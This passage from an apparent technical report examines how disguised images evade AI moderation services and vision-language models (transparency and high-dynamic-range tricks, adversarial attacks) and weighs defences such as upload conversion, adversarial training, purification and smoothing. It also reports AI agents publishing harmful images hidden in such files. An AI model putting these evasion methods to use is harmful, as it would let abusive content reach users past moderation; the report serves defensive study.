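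OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each had both a moderation service and a vision-language model in the test. Each company's vision-language model caught every image, while its moderation service, the product it sells for screening uploads, caught none. These failures are hard to blame on a lack of technical knowledge, because each company already had software that handled transparency well enough to expose the images.

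The comparison can't show whether the eight successful models work because vendors responded to the paper. A company may have rewritten its image-loading code for an unrelated reason, or adopted a newer library that blends by default. The results include no vendor's account of a deliberate fix.

There is also no comparable earlier measurement. Xia and Chen tested older models, mostly on ordinary recognition, while Shen and colleagues tested current ones on sexual content. Xia and Chen listed a Tencent image-recognition service among the 98 that ignored transparency, but this was not necessarily the moderation service that did well in 2026, which may have handled transparency correctly all along. Because the published comparison covers only forbidden images, a system that treated any unusual transparency as suspicious would have scored just as well as one that blended the picture properly.

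Xia and Chen listed Google's Cloud Vision service as one of the two exceptions because it filled in a white background. That should have exposed the disguised images, yet the service's explicit-content feature missed all 100 in 2026. Google may have changed how it opens files, or the explicit-content feature may open them differently from the rest of the service. One of the two papers could also be wrong about the service.

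### High-dynamic-range photos

Many recent phones take photos that look brighter and more detailed on a suitable screen. The file contains an ordinary picture and a map of how such a screen should adjust each pixel. If labelling software ignores the map, it labels only the ordinary picture. This is normally harmless because both versions show the same scene, but the format doesn't require them to.

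Photo enthusiasts have shown since 2024 that one such file can display two different pictures. Instagram and Threads added support for these photos that year, and an international standard followed in 2025. The possibility was therefore publicly known well before Shen and colleagues measured its effect on moderation.

The researchers found that all six moderation services and all nine vision-language models missed every one of the 100 sexual images. The models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, which are among the most capable available. When the researchers saved the high-dynamic-range view as an ordinary image and sent that instead, every system caught all 100. This control is the best evidence that the systems could easily recognise the content but never received it from the original files.

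The technique avoids the main limits of AlphaDog, since it works in full colour and in JPEG, the most common photo format. Ten people with suitable devices compared 20 of the resulting pictures with the originals and reported no differences. However, the technique works only if the website keeps the map when it processes the upload, and if the viewer's screen and software use it. A website that strips out the map is therefore already protected.

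Shen and colleagues also tested five AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. They asked the agents to do jobs such as preparing a newsletter using only images suitable for a general audience. Four published the harmful images in at least 98% of 120 cases. The fifth, built by DeepSeek, did so in 32%.

DeepSeek's agent did better because it kept reassessing the images and inspected the data stored alongside them. This took an average of 42 tool calls and nearly eight minutes per task, compared with 8 to 11 calls and about a minute for the others. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, detected the mismatch only twice, both times after an unusually large file led it to look inside. An agent can therefore discover the mismatch by examining the file, rather than by getting better at recognising what is in the picture. Eight minutes per task would be far too slow for a service that screens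 millions of uploads.

A short program can do the same inspection much more cheaply. The simplest version decodes both pictures and sends each to the labeller. This may be enough for moderation, although it doubles the number of pictures to label. It protects an agent less well, because two pictures can each be harmless but show different prices or email addresses.

Shen and colleagues built a consistency check that directly compares the two pictures in a file. It removes the differences in brightness that a genuine photo would have, then looks for differences in structure and colour. It scores each area separately and uses the worst score, so that averaging over the whole picture doesn't hide a small alteration.

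The check flagged all 600 attack images the researchers tried, including complete replacements, small local edits and a greyscale version of the attack. It wrongly flagged 1 of 134 genuine camera photos from eight phone models. The researchers also tried 100 attacks designed with knowledge of the check, altering characters so that the two pictures contained different text. One of these got past the check with the two texts still different.

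These are good results, but the number of genuine photos is small. One false alarm in 134 is 0.75%, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4%, which would be a heavy burden on a large photo-sharing site. The photos were also original camera files from the galleries of phone review websites, so this test doesn't cover edited photos. People often add captions, stickers or filters before they post a photo, and an editing app that alters the ordinary picture without updating the map would create a real but innocent mismatch.

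The adaptive test is more encouraging for moderation than for agents. Changing a few characters is about the smallest useful difference between two pictures, so it should be among the hardest for the check to find. Someone who wants to show pornography to people and a landscape to the service needs two pictures that differ far more. Still, the same researchers designed both the check and the attacks on it, and an outside team with more time might find stronger attacks.

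Shen and colleagues reported the weakness to moderation services, social media platforms, phone makers and the maintainers of open-source image libraries. One major social media platform, which they don't name, confirmed it, rated it high severity and paid a bounty. The other reports were still under review when the paper appeared, and it mentions no completed fix.

### Labelling exactly what users will be shown

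The general remedy is for a website to convert each upload once into a plain picture, with no transparency, brightness map or extra frames. It then sends that picture to the labeller, shows it to users and never displays the original file. Shen and colleagues recommend giving users and agents the same verified version, as an alternative to their consistency check. The preview that Trail of Bits proposes is a weaker form of the same idea, because it relies on the user to notice that something is wrong.

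The great advantage of converting every upload is that nobody has to anticipate the particular trick. AlphaDog's detector checks for suspicious transparency and would miss a brightness map, while the check for brightness maps doesn't examine transparency. A site that had been converting all its uploads since 2024 would have been safe from the 2026 technique before anyone published it, and would also have avoided the mismatch over animations.

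A labelling vendor usually can't apply this remedy alone, because it only receives a file and returns labels. The customer then decides what to publish, most often the original file. A vendor could reject files that different software might display differently, or return a copy of the picture it scored for the customer to publish. It could at least document how it treats transparency and brightness maps, as Google already does for animations. Small customers are unlikely to work this out themselves, and they presumably depend most on a bought-in service.

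A social media platform is in a better position because it controls both the check and the display. But conversion would also do it more harm, because its users would lose the brighter photos their phones are designed to take, along with animations and transparent stickers. A marketplace for second-hand furniture could give these up without much complaint, but a photo-sharing app probably couldn't, so it makes more sense for the app to keep the original and run the consistency check on files that contain a brightness map.

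The remedy only partly works for resizing. A model often works on a much smaller picture than people want to look at, so a site can't show users exactly what the model receives unless it shows them thumbnails. But it can reduce the difference by first converting every upload to 640 by 480 pixels, the size Google recommends for most labelling, and displaying that version. Even the crudest shrinking to 224 by 224 then uses about 16% of the displayed pixels, compared with 5% in the earlier example, and a method that averages every pixel does much better.

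Conversion also doesn't stop pictures that fool the model even when the service and the viewer see the same image. Uploaders who can no longer exploit a mismatch can go back to ordinary edits or optimised changes. Conversion is still a large improvement for the site. The high-dynamic-range technique got every test image past all six moderation services, while the most damaging single edit in the 2026 audit succeeded less than half the time against the weakest of the three services tested.

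## How much does retraining on camouflaged images help?

A website that converts its uploads can ensure that the service labels the picture people see, but the model may still mislabel it. The most direct remedy is to train the model on altered images with their correct labels. This is adversarial training in the broad sense, and developers do it in three ways that differ greatly in how much computing they take and how well they work.

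The quickest way to counter a published trick is to add examples of it to the training data. Li and colleagues did this with their small open model, which seemed mostly to learn what the tricks looked like. Microsoft also reportedly retrained its face-matching service to resist photo cloaks, faint alterations meant to prevent a match.

Distortion training covers a wider range of edits. The developer alters ordinary training pictures at random, with noise, blur, cropping or colour changes, so that the model learns to give many versions of a picture the same label. Developers mostly do this to help models cope with the variety of real photos, but it ought to help against ordinary edits too, which most evaders probably use. *Rethinking Data Augmentation* found that resistance to attack depends strongly on how often the training pictures are altered, contrary to what researchers had recently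 claimed. Two vendors could therefore both truthfully advertise distortion training but offer quite different protection.

From here on, this report uses "adversarial training" in the strict sense of searching for the worst alteration each time the model learns from a picture. The search targets the current version of the model, so the altered pictures change as the model improves.

### Training against the worst allowed change

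Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. Training should find the weights that achieve

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, written as a list of numbers, and y is its correct label. The change to each number is δ, so x + δ is the altered image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The loss, L, is high when the model gives the correct label a low score. The model's weights, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. E is the average over the images and labels the model is meant to handle, in practice the training collection.

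For each image, the "max" step in the formula finds the allowed change that does the most damage. The rest of the formula adjusts the weights to minimize the average of that damage across all the images. Ordinary training omits the "max" step.

The developer has to define S in advance, usually by limiting how far any single number in the image may move. In the standard test on small images, the limit is 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 such numbers, too many to try every combination. Instead, a program computes the gradient, moves every number slightly in the direction that raises the loss, pulls any that have crossed the limit back to it, and repeats.

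If the loss were small for every allowed change to an image, none of those changes could fool the model. But the search might miss the worst change, so finding only small losses doesn't guarantee this. Mądry and colleagues checked the search by starting it from 100,000 random points around individual test pictures. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better, which is weaker than a proof but has held up well. Their best model for small images labelled 46% correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs a common set of attacks on published models, now lists their method at 44%.

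### What the search costs

Retraining on camouflaged images typically takes ten search steps per update. Each step runs the model forwards and backwards, much as an ordinary update does, so the ten steps plus the update itself need roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

A finer count puts retraining on camouflaged images at nine times the computation of ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses one forward run of the model as the unit. An ordinary update takes 3 units, 1 to run forwards and 2 to run backwards. A search step takes only 2, because the program needs the gradient for the image and not for the weights, so ten steps take 20. The version of the method used in the paper needs 1 more unit to process the unaltered picture before the search, and 6 for an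 update that compares the altered picture with the original. The total is 27 units, compared with 3 for an ordinary update.

A training run that took a day would take nine. That is tolerable for a small moderation model but a serious problem for a general model that is already very expensive to train. Adversarial training also seems to need bigger models and more data. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to resist attack than to label ordinary images, and Bartoldson's team trained their best model on 300 million generated images, while the original dataset has only 50,000 training images.

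### What it buys

The table shows results on small images with 10 or 100 categories and on ordinary photographs with 1,000. The figures for photographs come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared RobustBench's entries with normally trained models. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Test and model | Correct on clean images | Correct under attack | Attack success rate |
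| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 categories, ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 categories, Mądry's method | 87.1% | 44.0% | 49% |
| 10 categories, current leader | 93.7% | 73.7% | 21% |
| 100 categories, current leader | 75.2% | 42.7% | 43% |
| 1,000 categories, current leader | 78.8% | 62.1% | 21% |

Going from 0% to 74% is a substantial improvement, particularly since the attackers had full access to the model. Outside attackers usually lack that access, so they should succeed less often. Mądry and colleagues' model labelled 46% of small images correctly when the alterations were designed against it, and more than 64% when they were designed against another model.

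The table overstates how much easier the photographs are than the small images, because the attack on the photographs can change each number by at most 4 steps instead of 8. The leading photograph model's 62.1% may also be too high, because it comes from the standard set of attacks alone. That model adds a technique called MeanSparse to an adversarially trained network. On the 10-category test, RobustBench lists a MeanSparse model whose score fell from 75.3% to 73.1% under an attack suited to that technique. With 100 categories, it lists a similar fall, from 44.8% to 42.3%.

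As Bunzel points out, the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the standings are a poor guide to the last two years of research. They also leave out at least one strong earlier result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% on photographs under the same set of attacks, from a model with a billion weights trained on a billion images. Nearly all the photograph models Bunzel counted used no extra training data, so a developer with a large budget had room to do better.

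Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data, then extrapolated from the results to estimate how much more computing power would help. They predicted that accuracy under attack on the 10-category test would rise slowly and level off near 90%. Matching people would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024. An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong, and better methods might get there sooner, but it suggests that adding computing power to current methods won't be enough to solve the problem.

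Part of the remaining gap arises because the attack can change what a picture appears to show. When the researchers attacked their best model, it mislabelled 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to label those pictures, and the researchers judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. Some looked like something else to people as well as to the model. Excluding those 727 pictures raises the model's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%.

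The 727 spoiled pictures would be useless as camouflage, since an evader needs people to recognise what the image shows. If a model can be fooled only by pictures that also fool people, the defender has won. On this test adversarial training has got part of the way there, though about 1,900 pictures still fooled the model while remaining readable. (Three judges from the team that built the model make for a small study, and the tiny pictures were often hard to label even before the attack.)

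### The price on honest pictures

Adversarial training usually makes a model worse at labelling unaltered images. Bunzel found that adversarially trained models for photographs were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models with the same architecture. The leading one was 12.2 points behind the best ordinary model of any kind. There were exceptions, but none beat its ordinary counterpart by more than 0.4 points.

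The accuracy lost through retraining seems to rise with the number of categories. On small images, where Bunzel could match the architecture exactly, the average loss was 7.9 points with 10 categories and 14 points with 100. This suggests that retraining would hurt general labelling services, which may choose among thousands of labels, more than moderation services, which have only a few.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean photographs for every user, whether or not anyone attacks. Suppose an ordinary model correctly labels 81.6% of clean photographs and 0% of attacked ones, while an adversarially trained model labels 73.1% of clean photographs and 46.7% of attacked ones correctly. The 0% comes from the small-image test, and the other figures are roughly the averages for the photograph models. At these rates, the adversarially trained model labels more pictures correctly overall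 only if more than about 15% of uploads carry an optimised attack. Nothing in the phishing study suggests that optimised attacks are anywhere near that common.

This calculation counts every mistake equally, but a moderation team wouldn't, because letting one abusive picture through may be worse than sending ten holiday photos to a reviewer. It still helps explain why vendors might hesitate to retrain. According to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), most real-world image classifiers at the time did not use adversarial training because it reduced accuracy on unaltered images, slowed training and was harder to implement. The loss of accuracy has shrunk since then, but it is hard to tell from outside whether vendors have since adopted it.

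### Changes outside the allowed set

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness to changes outside S, most obviously larger ones. A model trained against changes of up to 8 steps may fail at 12, even if people barely notice the difference.

The type of change matters as well. Turning a single black pixel white changes its values by 255 steps, far beyond the limit, but hardly anyone would see it. Brightening a whole photo by 20 steps also breaks the limit, but wouldn't look odd to a person. A sticker changes a few pixels a lot, while the fixed edits in the 2026 moderation audit change the colours of the whole picture. All of these can leave the content recognisable, so a limit on each pixel is only a crude measure of what people notice.

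Researchers can measure the size of a change in other ways, such as the total over all pixels, and a model that does well by one measure can do badly by another. *Auto-ART* (2026) puts the worst-case gap between measures at 23.5 percentage points, averaged over ten models from RobustBench's small-image leaderboard. A developer can train against several types of change at once, but someone has to think of each type first, and each one adds to the search.

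Protection carries over to some extent to kinds of changes a model hasn't trained against. The billion-weight model in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* was trained against changes limited pixel by pixel, yet it beat earlier models trained that way by about 13 and 14 points on two measures it hadn't trained for. So scale can widen the protection as well as strengthen it. But both measures describe small numerical changes to pixels, so good results on them are weak evidence that a model can handle a rotated picture, a patterned shirt or a message hidden in a landscape.

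### When the attacker has a different model

The leaderboards test models against an attacker who can see inside them. Someone trying to get past a commercial service more often has to rely on transfer, which means building the attack on one model and using it against another. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) showed that attacks are much less effective when the two models differ in training data, architecture or the balance between categories. If such attacks are already weak, the benefit of adversarial training might not justify its drawbacks.

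In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) tested how much retraining helps on three simple tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs and men from women. For each task, they collected one set of pictures through Bing and another through Google. Combining these two sources with three architectures, four levels of class balance and ten training methods gave 240 target models per task. They then ran about 130,000 tests using seven optimised attacks and six ordinary image edits.

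One of the ten methods was ordinary training. The other nine trained on one altered picture for every four clean ones, and together they cover all three practices described above. Several used examples of known attacks prepared in advance, and three used only noise or other ordinary edits. The "adaptive" method comes closest to adversarial training in the strict sense, because it creates new altered pictures during training and gradually makes them stronger.

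Here, the benefit of retraining means the relative fall in the attack success rate. If an attack succeeds 50% of the time before retraining and 20% afterwards, the benefit is (50 − 20) ÷ 50, or 60%. A negative benefit means retraining made the model easier to fool.

Adaptive training did best overall. Against attacks that had worked at least 60% of the time, it often cut successes by more than 60%, and by 97% in the best case. Training on a mixture of ordinary edits gave smaller but steadier gains against weak attacks and struggled against strong ones. A single method may therefore not protect a moderation service from both common edits and the occasional expert.

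Eight of the nine methods changed performance on clean images by less than 0.2% on average, and the other lowered it by about 4%. These results look far better than Bunzel's, but telling cats from dogs is easy and four fifths of the training images were clean. Lighter training on a simple task may well have little effect on clean performance, but that doesn't mean a service could get the protection shown on the leaderboards with an equally small loss.

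In 20.5% of the tests, retraining backfired, and the attack success rate rose by 36% on average. That figure is relative, so a rise from 2% to 3% counts as a 50% increase, although only one more picture in a hundred gets through. Nearly three quarters of the backfires involved attacks that had succeeded less than 20% of the time before retraining. Attacks that had succeeded at least 40% of the time accounted for under 8% of the backfires, and their success rates rose by less than 6% on average.

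Backfires were more common when the attacker's model differed from the target. The researchers report each case's share of all backfires, not its backfire rate, but the rate can be estimated from the study's design. The two models match in every respect in 1 of 24 pairings, which produced 1.6% of the backfires, and differ in every respect in 6 of 24, which produced 28.7%. This gives a backfire rate of roughly 8% when the models match completely and 24% when they differ in every respect, which is the usual situation for an outsider attacking a commercial service.

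Adversarial training seems worthwhile against attacks that would otherwise succeed often, and nearly pointless against those that rarely succeed. Before retraining, a vendor should therefore find out which attacks transfer to its own model, since that depends on details the leaderboards don't cover.

The exact numbers are only a rough guide, because the three architectures are old and small by today's standards, and choosing between two categories is much simpler than applying a moderation policy. More importantly, the attackers prepared their images using only models that hadn't been trained on camouflaged images. An attacker who expected this defence could first train a similar model and use it to prepare the images, which might remove some of the benefit.

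### Are larger, more general models sturdier anyway?

Large general models might resist camouflage without being retrained on camouflaged images. They are trained on far more images than a specialised classifier, and may have learned to rely on more reliable cues.

Without training for the test, GPT-4 correctly labelled 44% of the 2,629 pictures that had fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best model. But the attack was designed to fool that model, so GPT-4 faced only the effects that carried over to it. Three people averaged about 64% on the same pictures, well above GPT-4's score.

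The 2026 moderation audit is less encouraging. Alecci and colleagues concluded from it that building a moderation service on a general model does not by itself provide a reliable security boundary.

Jia and colleagues' tests also support this, since their new attack more than cancelled the progress OpenAI's models had made against older attacks. General models do seem to be getting harder to fool with older attacks, but that doesn't make them resistant to new ones.

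The obvious next step would be adversarial training of a leading general model, but the ninefold increase in computation is a serious obstacle at that scale. Bartoldson and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned whether making such models robust is practical or even possible, given how hard it has been with tiny images in only ten categories. A vendor could limit adversarial training to the part of the model that reads images, or to a short final stage, but would then have to show that the complete system is still protected.

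Giving a model more time to reason might also help, as it can for people. In earlier experiments that Bartoldson and colleagues describe, pictures altered to fool ordinary networks also misled people, but only when they had to answer quickly. Pictures altered to fool adversarially trained networks could mislead people even when they had extra time, presumably because the alterations had removed the evidence for the right answer.

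A vision-language model is also limited because it can reason only about what its image reader passes on, which Jia and colleagues' attack corrupts. If the image reader has turned a weapon into something close to a bunch of flowers, reasoning for longer may not help. More time should be more useful when the image reader has kept the relevant details but the model missed them in its first answer, or when the model can use tools to re-examine the picture, such as by cropping or enlarging it, much as DeepSeek's agent inspected the mismatched files.

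### What customers can do themselves

If a vendor lets customers tune its moderation model, the customer supplies labelled pictures and the vendor adjusts the model to fit them. This is enough for the two simpler practices. A marketplace can add disguised listings that it keeps seeing, with the correct labels, and distorted copies of its ordinary pictures.

Customers of a commercial service usually don't have enough access for adversarial training in the strict sense, because the search for images that fool the model needs the model's gradients at every update. A customer could approximate the search by sending many queries, but would have to start again whenever the model changed. To do strict adversarial training, it would have to run an open model on its own computers, perhaps alongside the commercial service. The computing bill for a small model might be modest, and finding staff who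 can do the work properly would probably be harder.

*Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* shows, with a proof for a simple model and experiments on real images, that adversarial training can lower accuracy under attack when the training set is small. The result concerns attacks aimed directly at the features that identify an object, and it doesn't cover every form of tuning. Still, a small customer, such as a shop with a hundred disguised listings, can't assume that extra training will help.

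Measuring how much retraining helps requires test images that were kept out of training. A useful test set includes new examples of the alteration used in training, at least one kind of alteration the model wasn't trained on, and plenty of harmless images. Without the unfamiliar alteration, the customer can't tell whether the model has learned to handle camouflage in general or only the kind it was trained on. The harmless images matter because retraining can also raise the false alarm rate, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiment, and testing only on forbidden images wouldn't reveal this.

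## Can cleaning the image before labelling remove the camouflage?

A customer who can't retrain a vendor's model can still alter each picture before sending it. This preprocessing works with any labeller because it leaves the labeller unchanged. It relies on the camouflage being more fragile than the content. It can't help with the high-dynamic-range photos that Shen and colleagues made, because the service would clean only the harmless picture.

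### Compression, smoothing and resizing

The methods that need the least computation are ordinary image operations that take a few milliseconds. Smoothing replaces each pixel with a blend of its neighbours. JPEG compression splits the picture into small blocks, represents each as a mixture of simple patterns and rounds off the amount of each pattern, which may remove a faint alteration. Shrinking also discards fine detail, and is safe as long as the software averages all the pixels.

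These operations target faint changes and noise, and different filters suit different noise. Goodman and Wei recommended an averaging filter for noise spread over the whole picture, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood, for scattered black and white dots. A service doesn't know in advance which kind of noise an image will contain. Either filter can also remove small print or fabric texture along with the noise.

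How well a filter works depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about it. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, using web-shop pages that each showed five product photos. An open vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, had to pick the product that matched a request. The attack altered the photo of one wrong product so that the model would pick it instead. The changes were noticeable, but people could still recognise the products.

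With no attack and no cleaning, the model chose correctly on 93% of pages, and moderate JPEG compression lowered this to 90%. The researchers then tried a fixed attack, designing some of its alterations to survive typical web processing, including JPEG compression, but without knowing which cleaning method the model would use. With moderate compression, accuracy was 40% under this attack and 8% under an adaptive attack designed against that exact filter. Heavier compression raised accuracy under the fixed attack to 68%, but it lowered accuracy on pages with no attack by 7.5 percentage points instead of 3.

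An attacker can make cleaning less effective without knowing the exact filter. In a second test, with fainter changes to photos containing text, strong compression kept accuracy under attack at 67%. When the researchers added an attack prepared for a wider range of compression strengths, accuracy fell to 57%, still far above the 23% without cleaning.

Few spammers are likely to adjust their pictures to get past a filter, so a cheap filter could still be worthwhile against them. But the ordinary edits in the 2026 moderation audit included blurring and recolouring as well as noise. Smoothing makes an already blurred picture worse, and neither smoothing nor compression restores the original colours.

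### Taking a vote

A service can also label several altered copies of a picture, each with different noise, cropping or compression, and return the most common label. If an optimised change depends on the exact pixels, it will fool the model on some copies but not others.

If an altered picture fools the model on 10% of copies, independently each time, a majority vote over 11 copies will be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. At 60%, the vote will be wrong 75% of the time, which is worse than labelling a single copy. Voting therefore helps only against camouflage that usually fails once someone disturbs it. It also means paying for 11 labels instead of one, and the vote will miss a small object that disappears from most of the copies.

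An attacker can prepare for random copies by searching for a change that works on most of them. Lin and colleagues did this against a defence that added random noise. They drew fresh noise at every step of the search, which reduced accuracy to 12%, compared with 40% under the fixed attack.

### What a noisy vote can guarantee

Randomised smoothing is a voting method that comes with a proof. The service labels many copies of the picture, each with fresh random noise, and returns the label that wins most often. If the winning label would get a share p of all possible noisy copies, no alteration smaller than the radius R can change the winner:

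R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the noise level, the standard deviation of the noise when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

The formula makes sense if one pictures the noisy copies as a cloud around the original image, which shifts as a whole when the image is altered. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that get the winning label from those that don't. If 90% of the copies get the winning label, the boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the cloud's centre, and the cloud has to move that far before that label's share drops to half.

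With a noise level of 0.5 and a winning share of 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. An alteration of size 0.64 spread evenly over them changes each by 0.64 ÷ √150,528, or about 0.0017. That is about 0.42 of a grey level on a scale of 0 to 255.

The standard leaderboard attack on photographs is allowed to change every colour value by up to 4 levels, for a total change of up to about 6.1, nearly ten times the guarantee's radius. The guarantee doesn't cover turning a single black pixel white, which is a change of √3, or about 1.73, and visible camouflage is far outside it.

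Even this small guarantee requires noise with a standard deviation of half the range from black to white. That much noise looks like heavy static, so the model needs special training to label the copies at all, and they lose a lot of fine detail. The service also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. Even if 1,000 copies all get the same label, it can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to 1.23. More noise would extend the radius if p stayed the same, but p usually falls as the picture becomes harder to recognise. The proof covers only whether the label changes, so if the service mislabels the original picture, the guarantee applies to the wrong label.

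### Masking a printed patch

Mild smoothing leaves most of a printed patch or sticker intact. Covering the patch should work better, but its location is unknown. The service can try a mask at many positions, chosen so that any patch up to a certain size fits under the mask in at least one of them.

If all the masked copies get the same label, the service returns it. If they disagree, the service takes each copy with a minority label and adds a second mask at every position in turn. If the first mask covers the patch, the second only hides a little more of the unaltered picture, so the label should stay the same. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks will cover it and the label should change. The service accepts a minority label only if it stays the same under every second mask, and otherwise returns the majority label. If the model labels the unpatched picture correctly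 under every pair of masks, no patch that fits under one mask can change the result.

With 36 mask positions, a picture without camouflage needs 36 labels if all the masked copies agree, and about 36 more for each copy that disagrees. The larger problem is that a mask may hide the only evidence for the right answer. When Lin and colleagues blanked out the photo of the requested product on their web-shop pages, accuracy fell to 21%, compared with 20% for guessing. Blanking out one of the other photos had almost no effect. A mask over a small weapon or hate symbol would presumably reduce a moderation service's accuracy in the same way.

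A moderation service could flag a picture if any masked copy looks forbidden, so it would matter less if the mask hid the forbidden content in some copies. But then a harmless picture would have 36 chances to set off a false alarm. Either way, the guarantee doesn't cover a pattern larger than the mask, such as one printed across a whole shirt.

### Redrawing the picture

Purification uses a generative model to redraw the image, usually a diffusion model, which has learned to turn noisy images into clean ones. The service first adds random noise, ideally enough to obscure the camouflage but not the content. The model then removes the noise in steps and fills in lost detail with whatever looks natural.

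*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, and reported that it clearly outperformed both adversarial training and earlier purifiers. The paper also named two major limitations: the method was too slow for real-time use and couldn't defend against colour changes.

The amount of noise matters a great deal. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) gives DiffPure's results at three noise levels. At the lowest level, accuracy was 74% on clean images and 41% under attack. At the middle level, accuracy under attack rose to 48%, while accuracy on clean images barely changed. At the highest level, accuracy fell to 62% on clean images and 42% under attack, presumably because that much noise also destroyed the images' content.

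DiffPure's early results overstated its robustness because the attacks used to test it were too weak. An adaptive attack needs the gradient through the whole cleaning process, but computing it through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so the 2022 paper used an approximation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this approximation because it depends on how well a numerical solver performs. *ADBM* (2024) reports that later researchers found the approximation flawed, and argues that their improved attacks still did not test DiffPure hard enough.

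Some of the remaining protection comes from randomness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test in which accuracy fell to 16.8% once the researchers controlled the random noise. Real attackers usually can't do that, but they can upload the same picture again and get new noise each time. A picture with a 10% chance of passing on each try has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

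*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) warns that testing each picture only once underestimates this risk. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) concludes that purification collapses when tests account for both randomness and repeated submissions. It also proves that gradient-based attacks effectively target the diffusion model, so the redrawn picture is itself misleading.

*TARO* (2026) repeated the DiffBreak attack, which uses smooth, gradual changes that are hard for a denoiser to separate from natural content. Accuracy on the small test images was 0% with a version of DiffPure and substantially higher with two newer purifiers, including the paper's own.

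Purification looks much stronger when the attacker doesn't account for it. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) seems to have used fixed attacks, which don't adapt to purification. In its tests, an older network labelled 77% of clean photographs correctly but only 1% of attacked ones. Purification raised accuracy on the attacked photographs to 64% but lowered it on the clean ones to 70%.

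Lin and colleagues' web-shop test compares lightweight filters and purifiers under both kinds of attack. Their main purifier is a shortened version of *Divide and Conquer* (2025), which adds more noise to the areas where the model's attention is highest. The stronger version adds extra noise everywhere else.

| Cleaning method | Correct on clean pages | Correct under a fixed attack | Correct under an adaptive attack |
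| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate JPEG compression | 90% | 40% | 8% |
| Added noise only | 90% | 40% | 12% |
| Purifier, same noise everywhere | 89% | 85% | 51% |
| Purifier, more noise in key areas | 90% | 88% | 58% |
| Purifier, stronger version | 88% | 89% | 81% |

The purifiers did far better than compression while losing about as much accuracy on clean images. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Compression and smoothing change a picture so little that an attacker can calculate the gradient as if they weren't there. A diffusion purifier changes even clean pictures substantially, so this shortcut fails and the attacker has to calculate the gradient through the purifier itself.

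The 81% in the last row is promising, but DiffPure's history is a good reason not to rely on it yet. The figure comes from 60 pages, and Lin and colleagues describe their adaptive results as upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them. The task was choosing between products, so a moderation service might get different results.

Two more elaborate ways of adding noise helped little or not at all. One purifier concentrated the noise where the model's attention was focused, but removing that feature made no clear difference. Another estimated how much noise each picture needed and got 57% of the attacked pages right, compared with 75% when every picture received the same fixed level. Accuracy on clean pages was the same either way. The estimator barely reacted to smooth alterations, which it couldn't distinguish from ordinary content, so a service can't rely on this kind of estimate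 to reserve heavy cleaning for the pictures that need it.

### What purification costs

The original *Divide and Conquer* method uses 200 denoising steps and took about 46 seconds per pass over a web-shop page on a high-end Nvidia chip. Lin and colleagues cut this to four steps and about one second, with similar accuracy. But they combined four passes for each decision, so each page took about 4.2 seconds. At that rate, a site processing a million pictures of this size a day would need about 49 such chips running constantly just for the cleaning.

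Cleaning damages text in images more than it damages product photos. Existing purifiers often shrink the input to the small size that their diffusion model was trained on. On questions about text in photos, this lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points even when the images had not been attacked. Purifying overlapping tiles of the full-size picture reduced the loss to 4 points, but only with a vote over 20 passes, which takes about 28 seconds per picture. Averaging four passes was faster, but accuracy fell by 11 points. For a service that looks for slurs on signs or phone numbers in spam, such losses could outweigh the benefit of cleaning.

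Cleaning only the important part of an image doesn't avoid this loss. Cleaning just the product photos reduced accuracy about as much as cleaning the whole page, because the damage that matters is to the pixels the model uses.

### Pictures hidden inside other pictures

Hidden pictures are easier to reveal by preprocessing because the harmless scene is mostly in the fine detail, while the hidden message is in the coarse pattern of light and dark. Blurring or shrinking the image removes the scene and leaves the message. Squinting or stepping back has much the same effect.

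Qu and colleagues tried various filters on their hateful illusions, and blurring the images and then evening out the contrast worked best. It raised the share that GPT-4o flagged from 3% to 70%, and the share flagged by Q16, an open moderation model, from 21% to 82%.

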